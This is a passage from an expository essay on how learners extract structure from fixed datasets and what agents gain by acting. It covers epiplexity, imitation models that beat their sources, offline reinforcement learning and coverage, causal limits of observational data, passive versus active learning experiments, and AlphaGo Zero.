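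They tested the idea on rule 54 with two kinds of model. One predicted the final row directly, while the other, which they call "looped", could write out the rows in between. At first, more computation gave the direct model a shorter total description and a higher epiplexity, probably because it was learning about more types of moving structure and their collisions. The looped model did worse, probably because it didn't yet have enough computation to work through all the steps. Above a certain amount of computation, the looped model suddenly became better than the direct one, and the shortest total description and the measured epiplexity both fell sharply. They think this happened because the looped model had learned to apply the rule again and again, which takes very little code. In the same way, the slow 100-bit program replaces a much longer one as soon as the time limit allows it.

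The simpler model was therefore the better one, as with the corrected addition table. A learner becomes more complex when it lacks the resources to do the calculation directly. Access to the rule could also keep a learner simple. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this idea to a simulator of financial crises. A risk model that sees only the simulated price movements has to discover their structure, but if it is also given the simulator's code, the remaining epiplexity can fall sharply. A learner without time to run the code would still have a lot to learn.

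Limits on computation explain how AlphaZero's large network could come from such simple rules. A short program can play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer is fast enough to run it. Finzi and colleagues contrast this program with AlphaZero's network, which has millions of parameters and runs with a moderate amount of computation. The network uses its knowledge of positions and plans in place of the full search.

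Finzi and colleagues consider the drop in the rule 54 experiment unusual. For text, images and other natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. In principle, a simulation of the basic laws of physics might replace all of that structure with a short program, but they think the simulation would take more computation than any physical observer could have.

### Structure that is useful elsewhere

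Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether that structure is useful. A model could learn thousands of facts about collisions in rule 54 that would never help it with another task. Finzi and colleagues state that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

The researchers did find a case in which higher epiplexity went with better performance on a new task. They trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position given first. Both formats contain the same information, but inferring the moves from the final position is much harder than working out the final position from the moves. Giving the final position first led to higher epiplexity, except when there was very little computation. The researchers then trained the models further on two new tasks. Both models did equally well at finding the best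 move in chess puzzles, but the one trained with the final position first was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This is one comparison in one game, and the second task depends on understanding the board, which a model must also do to infer the moves from the final position.

Training on cellular automata can also prepare a model for unrelated tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate language models on different elementary rules, then tested them on reasoning problems and chess moves. Models trained on complex rules did better than those trained on uniform or periodic ones, and often better than those trained on highly chaotic ones. They conjecture that exposure to complexity may be all that is needed to create intelligence.

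Later results suggest that the kind of complexity matters too. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a 12-by-12 grid whose cells have ten possible states. A small neural network with random weights updated the cells, and each training sequence came from a different network. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before the usual training on text, mathematics or code. In models with 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 4–6% compared with models that skipped the first stage. It also worked better than a first stage with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and one of the programming tests showed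 no statistically significant improvement.

The patterns contain no words and no facts about the world, so the models must have learned something more general from them. Each sequence follows its own hidden rule, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learn to infer this rule from what they have seen so far and then apply it. This resembles the counting method in the Markov chain experiment. Simpler patterns were the best preparation for code, while mathematics and web text benefited from more complex ones, so the best level of complexity depended on the task. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how little gzip, a common file compressor, could shrink the sequences. Pure noise scores highest by this measure, so the result doesn't test whether data with more epiplexity would have helped.

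## Learning from a fixed dataset

Data from a simple process can teach a model skills that the process itself never used. A model can also outperform the agent it imitates, sometimes without exploring the environment. The program that read the careless mouse's log and then always turned left beat the mouse because it left out the mouse's random errors. A learner with a fixed dataset can also join parts of different records, or copy only the best ones. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, wrote that he had found little discussion of whether imitating people limits a model to their level of performance. Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, call exploring the environment and collecting data essential for doing better than an expert, which is too strong as a general rule.

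### Averaging out errors

Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If a question is so misleading that each judge has a 40% chance of answering correctly, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

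A model that imitates many people can take such a vote without anyone counting the answers. It learns to give each answer a probability equal to the share of people who would choose it. If it samples its answers with these probabilities, it does no better than a judge picked at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can never beat the best of its sources if all of them are equally likely to have answered any given question, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. To do better, the model has to favour its most probable answer.

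The sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favors its more probable options. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. If three chess moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always plays the first move.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained three models to predict the text of games from Lichess, a chess website. The first learned from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300 and the third from players up to 1500. The models never saw a board or a player's rating. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect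 to score about 95% against them, so the first model was far stronger than anyone in its data. The third model was no stronger than the best players it learned from.

The first model gained most of its strength in a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The stronger players' moves did vary less. The researchers claim only that the models removed errors, and say their results aren't evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

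In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with invented facts, so they knew every correct answer. They trained a small language model on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, each of whom believed a random mixture of true and false facts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the experts. Each expert is usually wrong, but about 20 of them agree on the right answer while the others are spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer usually gets the most votes.

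### Shared errors

Real errors are rarely independent. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that when people act badly, their mistakes usually have a structure and don't look like uniform noise. If p is each judge's chance of being right and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' results, the share of right answers among N judges has a variance of

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out. N correlated judges are therefore worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. However many judges there are, this number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 for a correlation of 0.2.

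A large group of language models can be worth very few independent voters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. Different models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Both papers studied votes among trained models, but the same arithmetic applies to a model trained on data from people who share a misconception,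 and lowering that model's temperature makes it repeat the misconception more reliably.

Long tasks are a problem even when the errors are random. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who has a probability η of acting on a faulty policy at each of H steps. The learner sees only recordings of complete attempts and tries to match what the expert would achieve without the errors. In the hardest environments, the number of recordings it needs grows as (1 − η)^−(H+2). With an error rate of 10%, about 1 in 190 recordings of 50 steps is free of errors, but only 1 in 1.4 billion recordings of 200 steps. An error may take the attempt off the path that a flawless expert would have followed, and the rest of the recording then doesn't show what to do on that path. If the learner can ask the same unreliable expert about situations it reaches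 itself, the number of attempts it needs grows only as a power of H. The chess models did well despite this theorem because it describes the hardest environments, and chess is evidently not one of them.

### Experts who know different things

A model can also benefit from experts who mostly write about what they know. Imagine a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor for whom the figures are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If the lawyer writes nine in ten legal texts and the doctor writes nine in ten medical texts, a model that reproduces the mixture is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time in both fields, even without a low temperature. If both experts wrote equally often about both fields, the model would also score 70%.

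Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts a and b, such a model can beat both only if

E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r_x(a) is the reward that a's answer to question x earns on average, and g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a. In other words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. In their experiments, models trained on enough such experts became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Because the model learns whom to trust on each subject, this can work even when the non-experts share a misconception.

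Some questions require knowledge that no single expert has. One expert may know which country an invented person was born in, and another may know that country's capital, but neither can name the capital of the person's birth country. A language model with a billion parameters learned both kinds of fact almost perfectly, yet it answered only 34% of these combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly.

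### Joining recorded paths

A learner can combine actions in a similar way. Suppose a dataset contains two journeys, A–B–C and D–B–E, and only E has a reward. A traveller at A should go to B and then to E, although nobody in the data did this. A learner that copies whole journeys from A always ends up at C. One that copies what travellers did at each point reaches E only half the time. Finding the path A–B–E by combining the two journeys is called stitching.

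Offline reinforcement learning, which means reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, can find the path by estimating values. The value Q(s,a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. For each recorded step from a state s to a next state s′ with reward r, the learner updates its estimate to

Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

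where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, going from B to E has a value of 1 and going from B to C has a value of 0. Going from A to B is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whatever the traveller who started at A did next. This assumes that B is the same state for both travellers. If the road from A uses up the fuel needed to reach E, the amount of fuel has to be part of the state, and the two journeys no longer meet.

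Stitching matters most when there are many decisions and few good complete records. If a person makes 20 random choices among three options, the chance of any particular sequence is 1 in 3.5 billion. A thousand such records will almost certainly not contain that sequence, but they will contain each option at each step about 333 times, though in varying circumstances. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applies this argument to scheduling problems, using randomly generated solutions as data. The learned policy was not limited to the quality of any complete schedule in the data, which is consistent with stitching.

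Methods that imitate recorded sequences tend to stitch less well. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict actions from the total reward that followed them, and a user can then ask it for a high reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a model may not reliably produce a combination that no record contains. The record that starts at A ended without a reward, so nothing in it links A to success. Labelling actions with estimated values can overcome this. *QHyer* (2026) uses such estimates in a sequence model. In a maze where different policies had collected the data for different regions, the model joined the regions into a path to the goal, as did an existing value-based method.

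Two recorded paths may also pass close to each other without meeting, so the learner must guess that it can get from one to the other. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) distinguishes this case from exact stitching, in which the paths share a waypoint. *ASTRO* (2025) generates connecting paths using a model of how the environment responds to actions, then adds these paths to the data. The paper claims that its method is the first stitching method with substantial gains on OGBench, a benchmark with complex dynamics.

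### Untried actions and pessimism

The maximum in the update rule can make a learner overestimate the value of its actions. Suppose ten actions in a state are all worth 0.5, and the learner's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65 on average, so the learner will overestimate the action it chooses by about 0.15. The update rule then passes this error back to every earlier state that leads to this one.

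More data reduce the errors in value estimates for recorded actions, but nothing in the dataset corrects the estimate for an action that nobody took. If that estimate is too high, an agent that could act would try the action, get less reward than expected and lower the estimate. A learner with a fixed dataset keeps the error, and choosing the actions with the highest estimates leads it to those it knows least about.

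Pessimistic methods correct this by lowering the estimates for rarely tried actions. One simple version subtracts c/√n from the estimated value of an action that appears n times in the dataset, where c is a constant. With c = 0.5, an action that earned 0.6 on average over 100 attempts gets a score of 0.55. An action that earned 0.9 on its only attempt gets 0.4, so the learner prefers the first. An action with no attempts gets the lowest possible score. Other methods have a similar effect by keeping the new policy close to the recorded behaviour.

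A conservative learner will ignore an untried action even if it is excellent. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* notes that the learner has no evidence for giving such an action a high value.

### Coverage

Whether a pessimistic learner can find a good policy therefore depends on whether the data contain the steps of that policy. Let d(s,a) be the share of its steps that the policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s,a) be the share of such steps in the dataset. A standard measure of coverage is

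C(π) = max d(s,a)/μ(s,a),

where the maximum is over all the pairs that π visits. A small C means good coverage, and if even one of these pairs is missing from the data, C is infinite. The amount of data needed to do nearly as well as π grows roughly in proportion to C.

If the two journeys in the example are equally common, each of the four recorded steps makes up a quarter of the data. Half the steps in the policy A–B–E are A–B and half are B–E, so C = 0.5/0.25 = 2. The data cover the policy well, although they contain no complete example of it. If only one journey in a hundred is D–B–E, the step from B to E makes up 0.5% of the data, and C rises to 100.

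A pessimistic learner needs good coverage only of the policy it is supposed to match. Without pessimism, the data also have to cover the bad policies that the learner might mistake for good ones.

### Human games of StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. For *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents on about 1.4 million games, or more than 30 years of play, by people in the top 22% of the rankings. They could test their agents in the game but couldn't collect training data from these tests. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so no dataset can contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

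The basic agent imitated the players, a method called behaviour cloning. The offline actor-critic agent started from this clone. A second network, the critic, estimated each player's chances of winning, and training made actions more likely if they led to better positions than the critic had predicted. Another agent learned by imitation but used value estimates to search through possible continuations while it played. In the table, a higher Elo rating means a stronger player, and the game's "very hard" built-in opponent is rated 1000.

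| Agent | Elo rating | Wins against the built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1380 | 88% |
| Behaviour cloning, with further training on top players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| Imitation with search during play | 1578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar Final, which also learned by playing | 2968 | 100% |

The agent with search was about 200 points stronger than the basic clone, giving it an expected score of 76% against the clone. Mathieu and colleagues measured strength against programs, not against the people in the dataset, so these figures don't show that the agents outperformed those people. AlphaStar Final's much higher rating doesn't measure the benefit of interaction alone, because that program also used several orders of magnitude more computation and a separate network for each of the game's three factions.

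The successful agents made only one round of improvements to the players' behaviour. When the researchers let the critic follow the improving policy, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from the recorded play. Standard offline Q-learning, which uses the maximum described above, never won against the built-in opponent. An agent that used search during training also collapsed, because it settled on a few actions with overestimated values. Lowering the clone's temperature from 1 to 0.8 was a safer improvement, and raised its win rate from 84% to 88%.

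### Keeping only the best records

Imitating only the best players avoids value estimates but leaves less data to learn from. The StarCraft clone won 84% of its games against the built-in opponent when trained on 2.8 million recordings, counting each game once from each side. When Mathieu and colleagues trained it only on the roughly 65,000 recordings of players rated above 6000, it won 65%, and when they used only those players' wins, it won 51%. It did best, winning 89%, when it trained on all the recordings first and then on about 22,000 wins by players rated above 6200. The weaker players' games were evidently still useful for learning how the game works.

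Chess gives a similar result. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model on 1.07 billion games by players rated at least 1800, then on 26 million games by players rated at least 2200. The second stage raised the model's rating from 1837 to 1890. These ratings come from games against a weakened version of Stockfish and aren't comparable with the players' ratings, so the increase shows that selecting stronger players' games helped, but not whether the model surpassed the players.

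Selection alone can raise a learner from the average level of its sources to the level of the best ones, but no further. It can also favor lucky actions over good ones. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.5, while a gamble earns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. If we keep only the records with the highest reward, all of them will be successful gambles. A learner that copies them will earn 0.1 on average, a fifth of what the safe action earns. Selecting by a player's rating is more reliable than selecting by the result of a single game, because a rating averages over many games.

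### Two environments with the same records

By the data-processing inequality, a learner cannot work out the effect of an action from a fixed dataset that carries no information about it. This can keep the learner from finding the best action. Suppose the junction of the mouse's maze also has a door, which no mouse in the log ever opened. In one version of the maze there is a reward of 2 behind the door, and in the other there is nothing. The two versions are otherwise identical, and the log shows that turning left earns 1. Because no mouse opened the door, any given log is as likely in one version as in the other.

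A learner that receives the same log from both mazes must therefore behave the same way in both. Let q be the probability that it opens the door, and let it turn left otherwise. Its regret is the gap between the best policy's expected reward and its own. In the maze with the hidden reward, the best policy earns 2 and the learner earns 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, so its regret is 1 − q. In the other maze, the best policy earns 1 and the learner earns 1 − q, so its regret is q. The two regrets add to 1, so the learner must have a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the mazes. Neither a longer log nor a faster computer changes this. A pessimistic learner, which never opens the door, has a regret of 1 in the maze with the hidden reward and 0 in the other.

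In practice, learners fill such gaps by assuming that similar states behave alike. Zhang and colleagues' chess models had to make this assumption because most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once in their data. It works well in chess, where the rules are the same in every position. In the door example, the learner cannot use the log to check this assumption.

### Observation and intervention

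A dataset can contain every action and still not show what each one does. Suppose an observer watches thousands of mazes in which a lamp at the junction always points to the cheese. In one laboratory, the experimenter places the cheese and then sets the lamp. In another, she sets the lamp, and a hidden mechanism moves the cheese to that side. The records from the two laboratories are identical, with many examples of the lamp pointing each way, but turning the lamp by hand moves the cheese only in the second.

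Causal theorists distinguish three levels of question, which *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) defines formally. Observational questions are about what tends to occur together, interventional questions are about what happens if we change something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022, shows that answers at a lower level generally don't determine those above. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the theorem as saying that observational data leave interventional and counterfactual questions underdetermined for almost all structural causal models, which are sets of equations for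 how each variable depends on others and on chance. Particular questions may still be answerable if we know enough about the causal structure.

Medical records can mislead a learner if they omit something that influenced the choice of treatment. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and a drug lowers their death rate from 40% to 30%. For the others, it lowers the death rate from 10% to 5%. If doctors give the drug to 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others, 27.5% of treated patients die, but only 13% of untreated ones. A learner whose data omit severity would conclude that the drug more than doubles the risk of death, and more records of the same kind would only make it more confident. If the records include severity, the learner can get the right answer by comparing treated and untreated patients within each group. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) derives a related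 limit, that a learner generally can't tell from electronic health records alone how much they reflect patients' physiology and how much they reflect the way hospitals provide care.

The missing knowledge can also take many bits to describe. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of causal models with n variables in which a description of constant length can answer every observational question, but answering the interventional ones takes a number of bits proportional to n². An observer lacks this information even with infinite observational data. The gap may be smaller in systems outside this specially constructed family.

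But a fixed dataset can also include the results of experiments. If the doctors had decided by coin flip who received the drug, 17.5% of treated and 25% of untreated patients would have died, and the records would show the drug's benefit even if they left out the severity of each illness. A learner can get this information from someone else's experiment, and a language model can learn it from a medical journal. But a learner limited to a fixed dataset can't choose to run an experiment that nobody has recorded.

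## What an agent gains by acting

An agent that can act can open the door that no recorded mouse opened. Suppose the agent has 1,000 runs. It opens the door in the first run, then repeats whichever choice gives the larger reward. In the maze with the hidden reward, it gets a reward of 2 every time and has no regret. In the other maze, it misses the cheese once, so its total regret is 1, or 0.001 per run. A learner that has only the log must have a regret of at least 0.5 per run in one of the two mazes.

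This doesn't break the data-processing inequality, because what the agent finds behind the door is part of its data. Let W be the unknown features of the environment, Aₜ the agent's action at step t, Oₜ what it observes in reply, and Xₜ everything it has done and observed so far. If the agent starts with no information about W, then after T steps

I(X_T;W) = Σ I(Oₜ;W | Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ).

The agent's information is the sum of what each reply adds to the data before it. The agent's actions add nothing to this sum, because it chose them using only data it already had, but they determine which replies it gets. If the two mazes are equally likely, opening the door once adds 1 bit, and opening it again adds nothing.

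An agent can also learn from another agent's actions. If a mouse knows where the cheese is and turns left, anyone reading a log of its moves can infer that the cheese is on the left, even if the log omits what the mouse found. An agent may therefore learn more from an expert's log than from its own unskilled attempts. How much it gains by acting depends on how hard it would be to get the same data another way.

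### A lock with 20 steps

In some environments it is extremely hard, as Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove. They imagine an engineer who has to choose a logging policy, the rule that picks the actions while a computer records the data, before she knows anything about the environment. The policy may act at random, but its choices can depend only on the current state and not on what happened earlier. A learner then gets the records and has to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the hardest environments require on the order of

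A^min(S−1,H)/ε²

episodes, even if the engineer picks the best possible logging policy.

The hard environments in the proof work like a combination lock. Suppose a lock has 20 steps with two buttons at each. One button moves the lock to the next step, and the other jams it until the next episode. The agent can see which step it has reached but is rewarded only for opening the lock. Here A is 2 and H is 20. There are 22 states, including "open" and "jammed", so the exponent is 20. A policy that presses buttons at random opens the lock once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about once in a million. The learner could also work out the last button from a record of the lock jamming at the last step, but such records are just as rare.

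An agent that acts can remember which buttons moved the lock forward. In each episode it repeats those and then guesses at the first step it doesn't know. If the guess is wrong, the other button must be right, so the agent fails at most once at each step. It will fail at most 20 times before it opens the lock, and 10 times on average.

The combination contains only 20 bits, however the agent learns it. Half of the random episodes jam at the first step and another quarter at the second, so a million records may contain nothing about the last button, even though every one of them reveals the first.

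The factor 1/ε² comes from noise. If the reward for opening the lock varies randomly, distinguishing an average reward of ε from an average of zero takes about 1/ε² openings. With ε = 0.1, that is about 100 openings, or about 100 million random episodes. The number of states appears in the exponent because a small environment has few separate choices to get right, however long the episodes are. With four states and two actions, A^min(S−1,H) is at most 8. Xiao and colleagues point out that the problem becomes manageable if either S or H stays fixed. When there is only one decision, passive and active data collection work about equally well.

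If the engineer knows nothing about the lock, the best she can do is press both buttons equally often. If the lock always needs the right button, a policy that presses the left button 90% of the time would open it only once in 10²⁰ episodes. Xiao and colleagues prove that even when the logging policy is already close to the best one, halving the remaining gap in reward can take exponentially many episodes. Such a policy may collect most of the available reward without ever pressing the buttons that lead to the rest.

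But the theorem assumes that whoever chose the recorded actions didn't know the environment. One record from a person who knows the combination would be enough. The engineer also doesn't need exponentially many samples if she has a simulator that can start at any step, because she can then try one button at each of the 20 steps and work out the whole combination. In general, if she can sample every state and action directly, the number of samples she needs grows only as a power of S, A and the length of the task. The random records are so poor because they cover the later steps badly, and acting is one way to improve that coverage.

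Acting doesn't always help. If the lock showed only whether the complete sequence was right, the agent would have to try combinations one by one, which would take about 524,000 attempts on average.

### Two networks, one stream of data

The agent with the lock does better because it gets better data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether acting still matters when two learners get the same data. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

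In the "tandem" version, two neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights take the place of the animals. The active network plays an Atari video game and learns from the results with a form of Q-learning. The passive network trains on the same batches of data in the same order, but plays only when the researchers test it. The researchers ran this experiment on 57 games, with up to 200 million steps of play in each. The passive network generally performed much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their values tended to be similar for the actions that the active network usually took, and less similar for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training went on.

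Both networks make mistakes about actions that rarely occur in the data. If an agent has ten actions and picks one at random in 1% of its steps, an action it doesn't prefer will come up about once in every 1,000 visits to a state. When the active network overrates an action, the agent tries it, and the result corrects the mistake. The passive network overrates different actions, which the data rarely contain, so its mistakes are seldom corrected.

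Several variations of the experiment support this explanation. Q-learning trains a network partly on its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's estimates instead. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still learned poorly in all but the easiest games. Training it more on the same data made it worse. The passive network did better when the active network took more random actions, and better still when it could play for itself. Taking 10–20% of its data from its own play substantially narrowed the gap between the two networks, and taking half closed it.

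In an even more surprising experiment, the researchers copied a trained network, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's continued play. The copy started with the same weights as the original, so it only had to stay as good as it was, but its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when it learned only to predict the total reward the original went on to earn, which involves no bootstrapping. Its predictions for the recorded play became accurate, but its values for actions the original rarely took drifted, and it then chose the actions it overrated.

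The passive network received just as much information about the game as the active one, so a lack of information cannot explain the difference. Acting also produces data about the learner's own mistakes. But the same records were good enough to train the active network, so the difference reflects this way of learning more than what the records contain. Ostrovski and colleagues used a standard algorithm without the pessimism that offline methods add, and they limit their main conjecture to training without strong safeguards of this kind. When they kept the lower layers from active training and trained only the last layer passively, the passive network did as well as the active one. Other researchers had good results with passive learning from all 200 million steps at once, which Ostrovski and colleagues attribute to the larger dataset.

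### AlphaGo Zero against a student of human games

The tandem experiments compared learners that had different roles but the same data. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, instead compares two networks of the same design trained on different data. One learned from human games, and the other, AlphaGo Zero, learned from games against itself.

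Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every position in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through this move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with P = 0.4 that has been tried nine times gets a bonus proportional to 0.04, and an untried move with P = 0.1 gets one proportional to 0.1. The search therefore starts with moves to which the network gives a high probability, but turns to others if these get low evaluations.

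The program then chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. This move is usually much better than the one the network would pick without search. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the search results and its evaluations better match the results of the games. The next search then starts from a better network.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training. A second network was trained on human games, learning to predict the moves amateurs made on KGS, an online Go server. In professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0%. But AlphaGo Zero was the better player within 24 hours of training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games, still predicted only 51.3% of the professionals' moves. The AlphaGo Zero paper is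 inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of these games. According to its text, the human-trained network did, but in its table that network has the larger error, 0.207 compared with 0.177.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including common corner sequences, and later came to choose previously unknown variations over them. It learned some things in an unusual order. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in its training.

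The researchers also compared several versions of AlphaGo, allowing each five seconds per move.

| Program | Sources of training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human data and self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

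AlphaGo Lee had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In matches with longer thinking times, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, and a version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11.

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without human games, but it is less clear that using them would have made it weaker. AlphaGo Master used human data and still beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero defeated Master, but Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the human games alone.

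Search and network design also mattered a great deal. Without search, the 40-day network's rating was 2,130 points lower, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. In another test, Silver and colleagues trained several types of network on a fixed dataset of 2 million of AlphaGo Zero's games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with AlphaGo Zero's raised the resulting player's rating by about 1,200 points. These networks played no games during training, so a learner can also benefit from records of another program's self-play.

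By playing, AlphaGo Zero chose which of the enormous number of possible positions to study, and it kept choosing positions that mattered at its current strength. The games gave it no information beyond the rules, so the benefit came from directing its computation. The agent in the maze with the door, by contrast, needed a fact it could get only from outside.

The method also worked without knowledge specific to Go. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero used a network instead of the hand-written rules that earlier programs used to evaluate positions and order moves (Silver 2018). Silver and colleagues compared it, after 700,000 training steps, with the reigning champion programs, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi.

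### The argument for an era of experience

Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program's method is more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton extend this idea from board games to agents that act in the world. They expect human data to run out, and they also argue that imitating people cannot produce discoveries that no person has made. An agent's own experience has no such limit, because the data improve as the agent does. A stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would, so it keeps finding things to learn.

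Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the effects of actions, such as a measured change in a patient's health. In much of today's training, people judge an answer without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. An agent that learns from such judgements has no reason to propose a good plan if the judges wouldn't recognise its value. Silver and Sutton therefore expect agents to learn over long periods from a continuous stream of experience, and perhaps to develop ways of reasoning that differ from human ones.

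A model can outperform the people who wrote its data by averaging out their errors and combining their knowledge, so the claim about imitation is too strong if it rules this out. The claim is much more convincing for facts that nobody has recorded. The example of the 20-step lock also shows how useful it can be for an agent to use what it already knows to collect new data.

The comparison with Go is weakest on the time each trial takes. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games at about 19 per second. If each game had been a week-long experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 94,000 years. Researchers can run experiments in parallel or use a simulator, but a simulator cannot supply facts about the world that its builders didn't have. Rewards based on real effects can also be slow to arrive. For example, a faster computer won't shorten the wait for a treatment that takes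 ten years to show its benefit.

### Learning from records how to experiment

A learner can't get a lock's combination from a fixed dataset if nobody has tried that lock, but it may learn how to find the combination from records of people opening other locks. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn from such records how to experiment, and then do so in an environment with different causes and effects.

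The argument divides the task into two stages. Suppose an expert wants to raise one variable in a system of several. She first changes each variable in turn to see what it affects, then uses the results to choose the best intervention. The experiments follow a fixed routine, so an agent can easily imitate them on a new system and get the information it needs. It must still learn how to use such results, but in principle it can do so passively, from the expert's records.

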